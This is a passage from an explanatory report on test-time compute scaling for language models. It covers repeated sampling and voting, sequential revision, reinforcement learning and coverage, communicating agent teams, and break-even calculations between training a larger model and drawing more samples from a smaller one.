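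Stopping when the first sample finishes mainly saves time. For QwQ-32B, the paper lists a total of 10,400 tokens, which appears to leave out the tokens in the cancelled samples. The longest unbroken sequence was 9,600 tokens, so eight samples running until the first one finishes would generate about 77,000. Voting over all eight used 106,000 tokens, so the real saving would be closer to a quarter than to the nine-tenths implied by the listed total.

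Longer paths were not always more accurate, even on hard questions. On those questions, Qwen3-32B was right in 45% of its long paths and 22% of its short ones, while R1 was right in 48% of its long paths and 61% of its short ones. These paths happened to differ in length, so the figures don't show how making a model continue would affect its accuracy. Length limits may also have affected the results. For example, the study capped Qwen3-235B-Instruct at 5,000 tokens, so some of its long paths may have failed because they were cut off.

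### Why revising an answer can also stall

Sequential methods can get stuck too. Rance and colleagues studied three methods in which a model repeatedly builds on its earlier answers, including Self-Refine and Recursive Self-Aggregation. They tested each with three models on olympiad mathematics and puzzle games, for 27 combinations. In 53.8% of runs, the model settled within four steps on a set of similar answers that it then rarely left. They call such a set an attractor.

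An attractor is harmless if it contains the correct answer. If a model has settled on a wrong answer, such as 40 for Henry's trip, each revision may repeat the reasoning already in the prompt. In 15.4% of the pairs of runs that ended in attractors, one run settled on only wrong answers while the other's attractor included the correct answer, so the model could have solved some of the questions on which it got stuck.

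Rance and colleagues found that switching models at random between steps of sequential scaling helped, because a second model often moved away from an answer the first had settled on. The share of runs that got stuck within four steps fell by 21.2 percentage points on average. Coverage was 3.3 points higher than with parallel sampling from the same mix of models with the same number of attempts. With only one model, sequential scaling did not consistently beat parallel sampling.

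The switching also moved some runs away from correct answers, so higher coverage did not guarantee a more accurate final answer. Mixing models early and then relying increasingly on the strongest one raised the final accuracy of Recursive Self-Aggregation by 2.2 points on the olympiad questions. The study did not test frontier models.

### How far a longer path keeps helping

Extra length may stop helping once a reasoning path is longer than those the model wrote in training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) calls continued improvement beyond that point "compute extrapolation". Tillman argues that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did not show it, and that developers began to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields.

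The definition allows for a few unusually long training tasks. Let N be the amount of computation per task such that tasks using no more than N account for 99% of all training computation. Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates:

- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. A model that improves up to 20 times N has a ceiling of 20.
- The slope compares the improvement beyond N with a forecast from the curve below N. If accuracy is 60% at N, the forecast for ten times N is 70% and the measured result is 65%, the slope is 0.5.

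Outside users usually don't know N, but they can measure where accuracy levels off. If a model stops improving at 100,000 tokens and the user can afford a million, ten separate samples are a better use of the money than one long path. If accuracy is still rising at a million tokens, the user should test one long path against ten short ones on the pilot questions.

### Whether reinforcement learning narrows coverage

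Training can also give a single sample some of the benefit of repeated sampling. If a model solves a question 30% of the time, reinforcement learning can raise this to 80%, so the user pays for one output instead of many. Researchers disagree about whether this training also makes the model lose rare solutions to other questions.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one sample, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics questions, the original 32-billion-parameter model had about 9% higher coverage at 128 samples.

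A two-question example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the original model solves one question 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second.

| Average coverage | 1 sample | 5 samples | 10 samples | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | 46% | 58% | 99.7% |
| After training | 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

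Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to GSM8K questions that each model solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one valid solution from the original model for 24 of 25 such questions, and from the trained model for 23 of 25. Coverage followed a similar pattern on programming problems, where guessing rarely passes the tests.

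Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. One reason is that GRPO compares the rewards of solutions to the same question. If all 16 solutions to a training question are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that standard methods have this limitation, but argues that choosing training questions differently can overcome it.

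Later work disputes the conclusion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that the model learned to solve some during training but lost the ability to solve others. The losses increasingly hid the gains in the average. Training only on problems the model failed in all eight attempts raised coverage at 256 samples above the original model's, while training on problems it usually solved tended to lower coverage. Training only on failed problems would require a training rule that can learn from wrong answers, for example by making them less likely.

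The dispute also depends on what counts as solvable. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion as solving a problem that the original model could not solve with any number of samples. No experiment can establish this, because a model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would still fail all 1,024 of 1,024 attempts more than a third of the time. It is more practical to ask whether a problem became solvable within the number of samples a user can afford.

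The answer also seems to vary by task. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites long training runs in which coverage grew on some difficult programming tasks but levelled off on others. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that training mostly improves selection on tasks where the model already succeeds, but may produce new abilities on tasks that are slightly too hard for it.

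Lost coverage matters mainly to users who can check answers. In the two-question example, a correct answer with a probability of 2% would almost never win a vote, so a user who relies on voting loses little when it disappears, but a user with a test suite loses half the solvable questions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends that developers report which problems the original model solved but the trained model does not, along with the average score.

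### Training on the majority answer

A developer can also use the vote itself as a training signal. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, does this with questions that have no answer key:

1. Draw many samples for a question.
2. Treat the most common answer as if it were correct.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every sample with that answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the model and repeat with more questions.

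The trained model then gives the majority answer more often in a single sample. If 60% of samples for Henry's trip give the correct answer, 25, training pushes that share towards 100%, and a later vote adds nothing. If the majority answer is 40 instead, training makes the model more consistently wrong.

According to the paper, a model trained this way can become more accurate than the votes it started with. This is possible partly because a wrong label can still give mostly correct rewards. Suppose ten samples are all wrong, with two giving 40 and the other eight each giving a different answer. The method labels 40 as correct, so the two samples that gave it wrongly get a reward, but the other eight correctly get 0. Improving on one question can also help the model with others, so later votes on those questions produce better labels.

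Test-time reinforcement learning with majority-vote labels fails when many samples share a wrong answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the most frequent answer to a complex problem is often wrong, and that reducing the samples to a single label discards the other information in them. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites documented cases of training collapse. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise uses the samples to identify answers that are probably wrong. A strict threshold removes weak majorities, but it cannot remove an error that nearly every sample repeats. Althoubi's results suggest that reasoning makes wrong answers more likely to match each other.

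### Agents that share their findings

Parallel samples can also exchange information during generation. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave several copies of a model the same task and a shared log, with no copy managing the others. Each copy had to choose a different approach, post its results, and adopt another copy's approach only if it was clearly better.

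One paper tested teams of communicating agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 grid games whose rules the player has to discover. (Newer models now do well on it.) A team of three solved 4.6% of games, about as many as the best of 13 independent agents. A team of five solved 8.0%, matching the best of 33. The paper summarises this as k communicating agents matching 4k independent ones.

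The exact ratio depends on very few games. The five-agent teams had 40 successes in 500 attempts, 33 of them on two games. On one of these, LP85, teams succeeded 65% of the time, while single agents failed in all 64 attempts. The 33 independent agents match the teams' average without solving LP85. Their estimated score relies heavily on two other games that single agents solved once each in 64 attempts. The LP85 result is stronger evidence than the ratio that communication helps.

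Teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, but matching a three-agent team's success rate with independent agents took 3.8 times the team's tokens, and matching a five-agent team's took 4.9 times. With small budgets, independent agents did better because coordination used up effort before there was anything useful to share. When five agents shared one agent's usual allowance of moves, they did worse than a single agent.

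Teams did better than independent agents on two longer tasks with clear scores. On a problem of packing shapes into a rectangle, the best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945, while the best of 60 single agents, with the same total agent-hours, scored 0.883. In the winning run, one agent proposed placing each piece where it touched the most others, a second made the search fast enough to use, and a third extended it to the edges of the box. On the other task, a team of four agents compressed a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents.

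Communication did not help when agents could not reliably measure progress. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones. Park and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report in which coordinating agents found more software vulnerabilities than independent ones, but used more tokens and searched more widely. In the area both groups searched, the cost per vulnerability was similar.

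Very large teams may be less effective than several small ones. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on Qwen3.8-27B for 12 hours on tasks such as writing formal proofs and fast code for graphics processors. The best of ten teams of ten agents beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks. It also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where they tested such a team.

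If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best score of N attempts is μ + σa, where a is 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for 100. On a network node classification task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The expected best score is 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7 for 100 single agents and 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1 for ten teams. The teams' higher average outweighs their fewer attempts. One team of 100 has a single attempt, so it gains nothing from variation between attempts.

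This formula correctly predicted the better approach on 9 of the 12 tasks. With only about ten teams per task, each full-budget result for teams is a single best score that could easily change if the experiment were repeated. On the same classification task, letting an agent work for 12 hours instead of six raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, so running two six-hour agents was a better use of 12 agent-hours than running one agent for 12 hours.

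These team results all rely on a program that scores each attempt. Without one, a user might let the agents talk and then take a vote, but their answers would no longer be independent. Five matching answers could all come from one agent's mistaken claim in the shared log. The user can record each agent's answer before it reads the others' work, which gives an independent vote to compare with the team's final answer.

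## Comparing extra samples with a better-trained model

Compute used for extra samples could instead be used to train a better model. The better choice depends on how many samples a weaker model needs to match a stronger one and, because training happens only once, on how many questions the model will answer.

### What training and sampling cost

Researchers usually measure compute in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. For every token it processes, a model with N parameters does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations again. Training on D tokens therefore costs about 6ND. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) adds the two parts to get the total over a model's lifetime:

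total compute = 6N · (training tokens) + 2N · (tokens processed in use)

Ten samples from a 7-billion-parameter model therefore take about as much compute as one equally long sample from a 70-billion-parameter model. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N for these models is the number used per token.

The 2N rule is less accurate for long outputs because it leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Brown and colleagues used a fuller formula for the cost of one token:

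2 · (N + 2 · layers · width · tokens so far)

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. About 30,000 tokens into a text, attention over the earlier tokens takes as much compute as multiplying by the model's weights, so each new token takes twice as much compute as estimated by the simple rule of two floating-point operations per parameter. For answers of a thousand tokens, the difference is only a few percent.

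Operation counts are also an imperfect guide to running time and cost. *Kinetics* (2025) criticises earlier comparisons for largely overlooking memory access. A processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic.

### A break-even example

Suppose a developer can train a model with either 7 billion or 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Assume that combining 40 samples from the smaller model gives the same accuracy as one sample from the larger, and that every sample is 1,000 tokens long.

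1. Training costs 5.9 × 10²² operations for the smaller model and 5.9 × 10²³ for the larger, so the smaller model saves 5.3 × 10²³.
2. Each question costs 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations with one sample from the larger model and 5.6 × 10¹⁴ with 40 from the smaller, so the smaller model costs 4.2 × 10¹⁴ more.
3. Dividing the saving by the extra cost per question gives about 1.3 billion questions.

Below that number of questions, the smaller model is cheaper overall. A service answering 300 million questions a day would pass it in about four days, while a company answering 10,000 a day would take about 345 years.

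In general, if the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one needs k samples, and each answer has t tokens, the break-even number of questions is

Q = 3D(M − 1) / (t(k − M))

The result is very sensitive to k, the number of samples the smaller model needs:

| Samples needed to match the larger model | Break-even number of questions |
|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | none: the smaller model is never dearer |
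| 12 | 18.9 billion |
| 20 | 3.8 billion |
| 40 | 1.3 billion |
| 100 | 420 million |

Doubling the answer length halves the number of questions needed to break even. If each answer is 10,000 tokens long, as a reasoning model's might be, drawing 40 samples per question uses up the training saving after 126 million questions.

This calculation is for someone deciding what to train. A user choosing between two existing models doesn't pay for training directly and only needs to compare the cost per question. In this example, 40 samples from the smaller model would cost four times as much as one sample from the larger.

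The example also assumes that some number of samples makes the two models equally accurate, which may not be true. Most research on this question has tried to find out when the assumption holds.

### Early estimates of the exchange rate

In *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Epoch AI, 2023), Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how far extra compute per answer could replace training compute. They drew on evidence about repeated sampling, chains of thought and three other techniques, including search in board games. The table gives their estimates relative to models of that time, such as GPT-4.

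| Type of task | Extra compute per answer | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or separable parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many cheap attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The last row is the least certain. It extends a curve fitted to AlphaCode's results on programming problems over twice the range of the data. Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in it, partly because similar results from Minerva, an early Google mathematics model, levelled off. When AlphaCode could submit only ten programs per problem, cutting training compute by a factor of 10 required about 28 times as much compute per answer, and further savings were not possible.

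Conversely, they estimated that training a smaller model on more data could cut the compute needed for each answer to about a fifth, but would take about 16 times as much training compute. This can be worthwhile for a model with many users, and developers now do it routinely.

Later reports give similar rates but add little independent evidence. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, ten times as much compute per answer often helps as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining, the main stage of training. That estimate is based on Villalobos and Atkinson's report and on a 2021 study of the board game Hex, which they also used.

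*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares newer models on GPQA Diamond. To score 70%, a model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. MIRI describes this as an increase of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Either figure fits the first row of the table. The comparison counts tokens, so if the model with less training compute was also smaller, the increase in operations was less than 14-fold.

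### Equal-compute comparisons in 2024

Three studies in 2024 compared small and large models more directly. Their models are now obsolete, but their methods are still in use.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, varied both model size and the number of samples on GSM8K and MATH-500. With a small budget, the most accurate choice was to sample repeatedly from a small model. As the budget grew, the small model's accuracy levelled off and a larger model overtook it. For Pythia models on GSM8K, the best model size N for a budget of C operations per question followed

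log₁₀ C = 1.19 · log₁₀ N + 2.03

By this formula, if the compute budget grows 64 times larger, the model should be about 33 times larger and generate only about twice as many tokens. Most of the extra compute should therefore go into model size, even though the study is often cited in favour of small models.

The same study found that Llemma-7B, a mathematics model, needed about half as many operations as Llemma-34B for similar accuracy. A separate 34-billion-parameter reward model scored the samples, but the reported operation counts appear to exclude it. With weighted voting on MATH-500, 256 samples from the 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.5%, and 64 from the larger model scored 46.7%. The reported counts are 1.0 × 10¹⁵ operations for the smaller model and 1.2 × 10¹⁵ for the larger. Generating about 280 tokens per sample would account for all of these operations. Including the scorer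 would raise the counts to about 5.9 × 10¹⁵ and 2.4 × 10¹⁵, so the larger model would need fewer operations. This correction doesn't apply to plain voting, which uses no scorer.

Brown and colleagues compared the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct when both used the same number of operations. The smaller model always had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and the formal proofs of MiniF2F-MATH, but the larger model almost always did on CodeContests.

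A pattern in their data suggests why the result depends on the task. Coverage curves for models of the same family have similar shapes when the number of samples is on a logarithmic scale, but the weaker model's curve lies further to the right. The weaker model therefore needs a roughly constant number of samples to match each sample from the stronger one. If that many samples cost less than one sample from the stronger model, the weaker model is cheaper for the same coverage.

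These results apply only to users who can recognise a correct answer. Without a checker, the comparison on GSM8K reverses. In the logs that Bay and Yearick analysed, a vote over samples from the 8-billion-parameter model levelled off at 87%, while a single sample from the 70-billion-parameter model scored 93%. On MATH, voting with the smaller model reached about 41%, compared with 48% for one sample from the larger model.

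Brown and colleagues also compared prices at the time for fixing the 300 software issues in SWE-bench Lite:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

Companies' prices differ for reasons besides model size, so this comparison helps buyers but provides little evidence about the value of training compute. It also relies on the benchmark's own tests to identify DeepSeek's correct attempts.

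### How difficulty and use change the answer

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, included training compute in the comparison. On MATH problems, they compared Google's PaLM 2-S* with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters. The larger model gave one greedy answer to each question. The smaller model could use extra compute at test time, equal to what its size saved in training and inference.

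Solving the break-even formula for k gives the size of that budget. If R is the number of tokens the model generates in use for each training token, the smaller model can spend

M + 3(M − 1)/R

times the cost of one of its own outputs. For M = 14 and the three values of R in the study, the budgets are:

| R | Budget for the smaller model, in single outputs |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
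| 22 | 16 |

A model with few users can therefore use far more compute on each question. As R grows, the compute saved in training is spread over more questions, and the budget approaches 14 outputs per question, which equals the ratio of the model sizes.

The smaller model used its budget either to revise its answers repeatedly or to generate solutions guided by a reward model that scored each step. Snell and colleagues had trained the smaller model to revise because ordinary models of the time were poor at correcting themselves.

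They then chose the best way to spend the budget for each level of difficulty:

1. Draw 2,048 samples for each question and calculate the share that are correct.
2. Divide the questions into five groups, from easiest to hardest for this model.
3. Find the most accurate strategy for each group on half of the questions, and test it on the other half.

Repeated revision worked best on easy questions, while harder ones often needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the strategy by question difficulty matched the performance of ordinary best-of-N sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute.

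The smaller model with extra compute generally did better than the larger model on easy and medium questions, and when R was low. The larger model generally did better on hard questions, and did better more often when R was high. On the hardest questions, extra compute barely helped the smaller model.

The comparison favours the smaller model in two ways. Snell and colleagues did not count the compute used to measure difficulty, which took 2,048 samples, about eight times the largest budget in the table. They also used known answers to group questions by difficulty. A user without those answers would have to estimate difficulty from a scorer or a few samples, and would sometimes choose the wrong strategy.

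The study also kept the training data fixed when it enlarged the model. A developer with 14 times as much training compute could have divided it between more parameters and more data, which might have produced a stronger model for the comparison.

### Training a model that will be sampled many times

A developer who expects to draw many samples can plan for this before training. *Chinchilla*, a 2022 DeepMind study, found that for a fixed amount of training compute, a model does best with about 20 training tokens per parameter. That calculation excludes the compute needed to run the model after training. Training on more data than this, called overtraining, is already common because it makes small models more capable. Llama-2-7B was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter and Gemma-7B on about 860.

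In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked how planned sampling changes the best model size. Their method, Train-to-Test scaling, chooses the number of parameters N, training tokens D and samples k together, within two budgets:

6ND ≤ training budget, and 2Nk ≤ inference budget

The first version of the method predicts a loss, the average of −log(pass@k) over the questions in a task:

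L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

The first three terms come from *Chinchilla*. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, and the other two are the losses from having too few parameters and too little data. The new term, G/k^γ, is the loss from drawing too few samples, and it relies on the power-law pattern in coverage. All the constants come from fitting the formula to trained models.

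With both budgets fixed, a larger model leaves room for less training data and fewer samples. Substituting D = (training budget)/6N and k = (inference budget)/2N, then setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, gives the best size:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ

Without the last term, this is the *Chinchilla* condition. The left side falls as N grows and the right side rises, so adding a positive term on the right makes the two sides equal at a smaller N. The training budget then allows more tokens per parameter.

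The second version predicts pass@k itself. Like Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis of coverage, it allows for differences in difficulty with a Beta distribution of success probabilities. The distribution's mean μ and a concentration ν, which is higher when questions are more alike, both depend on the *Chinchilla* loss. With a = μν and b = (1 − μ)ν, the prediction is

pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

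where B is now the beta function.

Roberts and colleagues fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on 50 million to 120 billion tokens. They tested the models on eight tasks, four from existing benchmarks and four sets of short questions written by language models. Both versions recommended much smaller models and far more data per parameter than *Chinchilla* does.

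The researchers also checked these forecasts against real models. Of the 106 models, 85 came from an earlier project, and the researchers trained the other 21 themselves on unusually large amounts of data. When they fitted the formulas only to the 85 earlier models, the predictions for the 21 new ones had a relative error of 2.8% for the first version and 8.4% for the second.

The table compares the best overtrained model on each task with the best choice under standard scaling. Every model had the same training budget, 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations. The inference budget allowed about 27 samples from a model with 37 million parameters, but only one from a model with 901 million.

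| Task | Overtrained model, pass@k | Standard choice, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting a missing word) | 49.9% (37M parameters) | 27.3% (455M) |
| OpenBookQA | 1.4% (37M) | 0.3% (901M) |
| SciQ | 1.2% (37M) | 0.22% (611M) |
| ARC-Easy | 0.14% (149M) | 0.07% (611M) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84M) | 5.8% (901M) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37M) | 18.4% (901M) |
| Commonsense causes | 8.1% (37M) | 1.4% (901M) |
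| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37M) | 1.1% (901M) |

The overtrained model outperformed the standard choice on all eight tasks, though on three of them both models solved fewer than 2% of the questions. On five tasks, the standard choice was the 901-million-parameter model, which had only about five training tokens per parameter at this training budget. This is well below *Chinchilla*'s rule of 20, so a better-balanced model might have narrowed the gap.

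The advantage also remained after further training on three of the tasks. On SciQ, an overtrained model reached 66.8% after training on example answers, compared with 57.6% for the standard choice. The recommended amount of overtraining was somewhat lower in these tests, which fits earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. The study did not test reinforcement learning for reasoning.

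It is unclear how well these results apply to current models. The largest models in the study had fewer than a billion parameters, and the forecasts extend to training runs about 390,000 times larger than any in the data. The tasks also have short answers, and the inference formula doesn't include answer length. A small model that needed longer reasoning paths than a large one would lose some of its advantage.

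The results also assume a perfect checker, because they measure pass@k. Developers who expect users to choose answers by voting over samples would need to fit the formulas to vote accuracy instead.

Train-to-Test scaling also doesn't determine how to divide compute between training and inference. It finds the best model for a given training budget and a given inference budget per question. Minimising total compute still requires knowing the number of questions, as in the break-even example.

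### Eight attempts from a smaller model

Newer results on code show that extra samples can use fewer resources than the operation count suggests. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) compared eight attempts from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with one from the 32-billion-parameter version. For each task, a program ran the attempts on visible tests and, among those that passed, chose the one with the highest average log-probability. Hidden tests then determined whether the chosen attempt was correct.

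| Benchmark | 7B, eight attempts | 32B, one attempt | Speed-up with 7B | Energy saving with 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% | 2.0 times | 1.9 times |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% | 2.2 times | 2.4 times |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% | 5.9 times | 6.7 times |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |

By the 2N rule, eight samples from the smaller model take about 1.75 times as many operations as one from the larger. They still finished sooner because of how processors read memory. To generate the next token, a processor has to read all the model's weights once, but it can use them for several samples at the same time. For K samples, the time per token is roughly the larger of

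bN/β and 2KN/F

where b is the number of bytes per parameter, β is how many bytes the processor can read per second and F is how many operations it can do per second. The first term doesn't depend on K. On an Nvidia B200, the processor in these tests, the second term becomes larger only above about 290 samples. In practice, other costs appear sooner. On MBPP+, eight attempts took 1.73 times as long as one.

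The spare capacity exists mainly when only one person is using the processor. If 40 users each request eight samples at once, the processor must handle 320 sequences, and further samples slow everyone down. A hosted service also normally charges for every token, whether or not its hardware is busy.

The 7-billion-parameter model also used less memory, peaking at 21.6 GB compared with 73.0 GB for the larger model, so many personal computers could run only the smaller one. On those computers, extra attempts may be the only way to approach the larger model's accuracy. But the larger model had only one attempt, so the study doesn't show that the smaller model would be more accurate if both could retry.

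Laptop tests gave similar results, but the smaller models could make fewer attempts before losing their advantage. On two Apple processors, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B needed two to four attempts to match one attempt by the 14-billion-parameter version, and was still faster. The 3-billion-parameter version needed 16 attempts on LiveCodeBench, which made it slower and less energy-efficient than the 14-billion-parameter version.

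To save memory in a different way, Galanti and colleagues compressed a 27-billion-parameter model by storing each weight in about one bit instead of 16. This lowered its single-attempt accuracy by 2.2 to 8.3 points, but two to four attempts with tests made up the loss on every benchmark. Making four attempts with the compressed model was slower than making one with the original on one Apple processor, but about 1.6 times as fast on the other.

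### Where the smaller model falls short

Retries can help a smaller model catch up with a larger one only on problems it sometimes solves. On BigCodeBench, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models differed by 8.7 points with one attempt, but their coverage with 50 attempts differed by only 1.4 points. On LiveCodeBench, the coverage gap was still 5.7 points.

Results also depend on which tests are available. For BigCodeBench, Galanti and colleagues split each task's tests into a visible and a hidden set, so the visible tests were a good guide to the hidden ones. But a programmer with a new task may have no tests.

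They therefore had a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter model write its own tests. With eight attempts, it scored 1.1 to 3.9 points below one attempt from the 32-billion-parameter model on the four benchmarks. With 50 attempts, it was slightly ahead on two and behind on the other two. On BigCodeBench, it scored 53.5% with its own tests and 67.9% with the visible tests, because its own tests often gave the same results for correct and incorrect programs. On LiveCodeBench, 57% of tasks had no correct program even after 500 attempts, so neither better tests nor a better way of choosing among the programs would have solved them.

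### Why voting gained more on larger models in 2022

In the original self-consistency experiments, larger models tended to gain more from voting. On arithmetic, Wang and colleagues reported gains of about 3 to 6 points for UL2-20B and 9 to 23 points for LaMDA-137B and GPT-3. This seems to conflict with the idea that sampling mostly helps small models.

Part of the explanation is that a vote needs the correct answer to be the most common one, while a checker needs it only once. The gain from voting also depends more on a model's accuracy than on its size, as the results on MultiArith show:

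| Model | Greedy | Vote over 40 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 10.7% | 15.0% | 4.3 points |
| LaMDA-137B | 51.8% | 75.7% | 23.9 points |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 59.5% | 82.7% | 23.2 points |
| PaLM-540B | 94.7% | 99.3% | 4.6 points |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 96.2% | 100.0% | 3.8 points |

The gain from voting was largest for models that were right about half the time. The weakest model's most common answer was rarely correct, and the strongest model had few errors left to fix. A better model can therefore make voting more or less useful, depending on how accurate it is on the task.

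Voting with a weaker model was also a poor substitute for using a better one. On GSM8K, a vote over 40 samples from LaMDA-137B scored 27.7%, while one greedy output from PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with about a tenth of the operations. The models also had different training data, so size does not explain the whole gap.

### When samples can replace training

With a reliable checker, a weaker model can match a stronger one even if each sample has only a modest chance of success. Suppose a larger model solves a question half the time and costs ten times as much per sample as a smaller one. Ten samples from the smaller model reach the same 50% coverage if each has a 6.7% chance of being correct, since 1 − 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. If the chance is 20%, four samples are enough, at less than half the cost of one sample from the larger model. If it is 0.1%, the smaller model needs about 690 samples, which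 cost 69 times as much as one from the larger model.

If a model answers correctly in 6.7% of samples, a vote picks the correct answer only if every wrong answer is even rarer, which is unlikely. Voting over samples from a smaller model can therefore replace a better-trained model only on questions where the smaller model's most common answer is already correct.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) studies the same choice in a simple mathematical model. A linear model learns from n noisy examples, draws k predictions, and keeps the one that a judge scores highest. If the judge is perfect and training data is plentiful, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/k², so doubling the samples cuts it to a quarter, while doubling the training data helps much less. With a sufficiently inaccurate judge, extra samples eventually increase the error. The advantage of extra samples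 over extra training data also shrinks as the data becomes noisier, which is how the study represents a harder task. In an experiment where a weak judge chose among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers, there was likewise a best number of samples, but the paper leaves open how training and sampling trade off in real language models.

Training and sampling can also complement each other. Better training can make the correct answer the most common one when it was previously second, and voting over several samples can then select it more reliably than a single sample would. Training can also improve coverage. If it raises the success rate per sample from 0.1% to 2%, 100 samples will include a correct answer 87% of the time instead of 10%.

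Extra samples cannot replace training if the model lacks something every correct solution needs, such as a fact or a programming technique. Brown and colleagues suspect that this is why the Pythia models failed on CodeContests, since their training data contained less code than the other models' data. If a model finds the correct answer but the system fails to select it, a better checker may fix the problem with fewer resources than a better model would.

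### Deciding what to pay for

A user or developer can compare the two options with the same labelled questions as in the earlier pilot tests:

1. Decide how the system will choose an answer. Use a test suite or proof checker if there is one, and otherwise a vote.
2. Measure the smaller model's accuracy with that method at 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 samples.
3. Measure the larger model with one sample, and with a few samples chosen in the same way.
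4. If the smaller model levels off below the larger one, choose the larger model or improve the checker.
5. Otherwise, find the smallest number of samples with which the smaller model matches the larger one, and confirm it on new questions.
6. Compare the full cost per question, including prompts, checking and any difference in answer length. On local hardware, measure time, energy and memory directly.
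7. Before training a new model, put the number of samples into the break-even formula and compare the result with the number of questions the model is likely to answer.
8. Repeat the comparison separately for easy and hard questions, since the smaller model may be good enough for the easy ones.

Suppose the larger model costs ten times as much per sample and scores 76% with one. The smaller model gives these results:

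| Samples from the smaller model | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a vote | 60% | 68% | 70% | 71% | 71% |
| Accuracy with a test suite | 60% | 74% | 79% | 83% | 86% |

With the test suite, eight samples from the smaller model are more accurate than one from the larger model and cost 20% less, provided that running the tests is cheap. With a vote, the smaller model's accuracy levels off at 71%, so reaching 76% requires the larger model.
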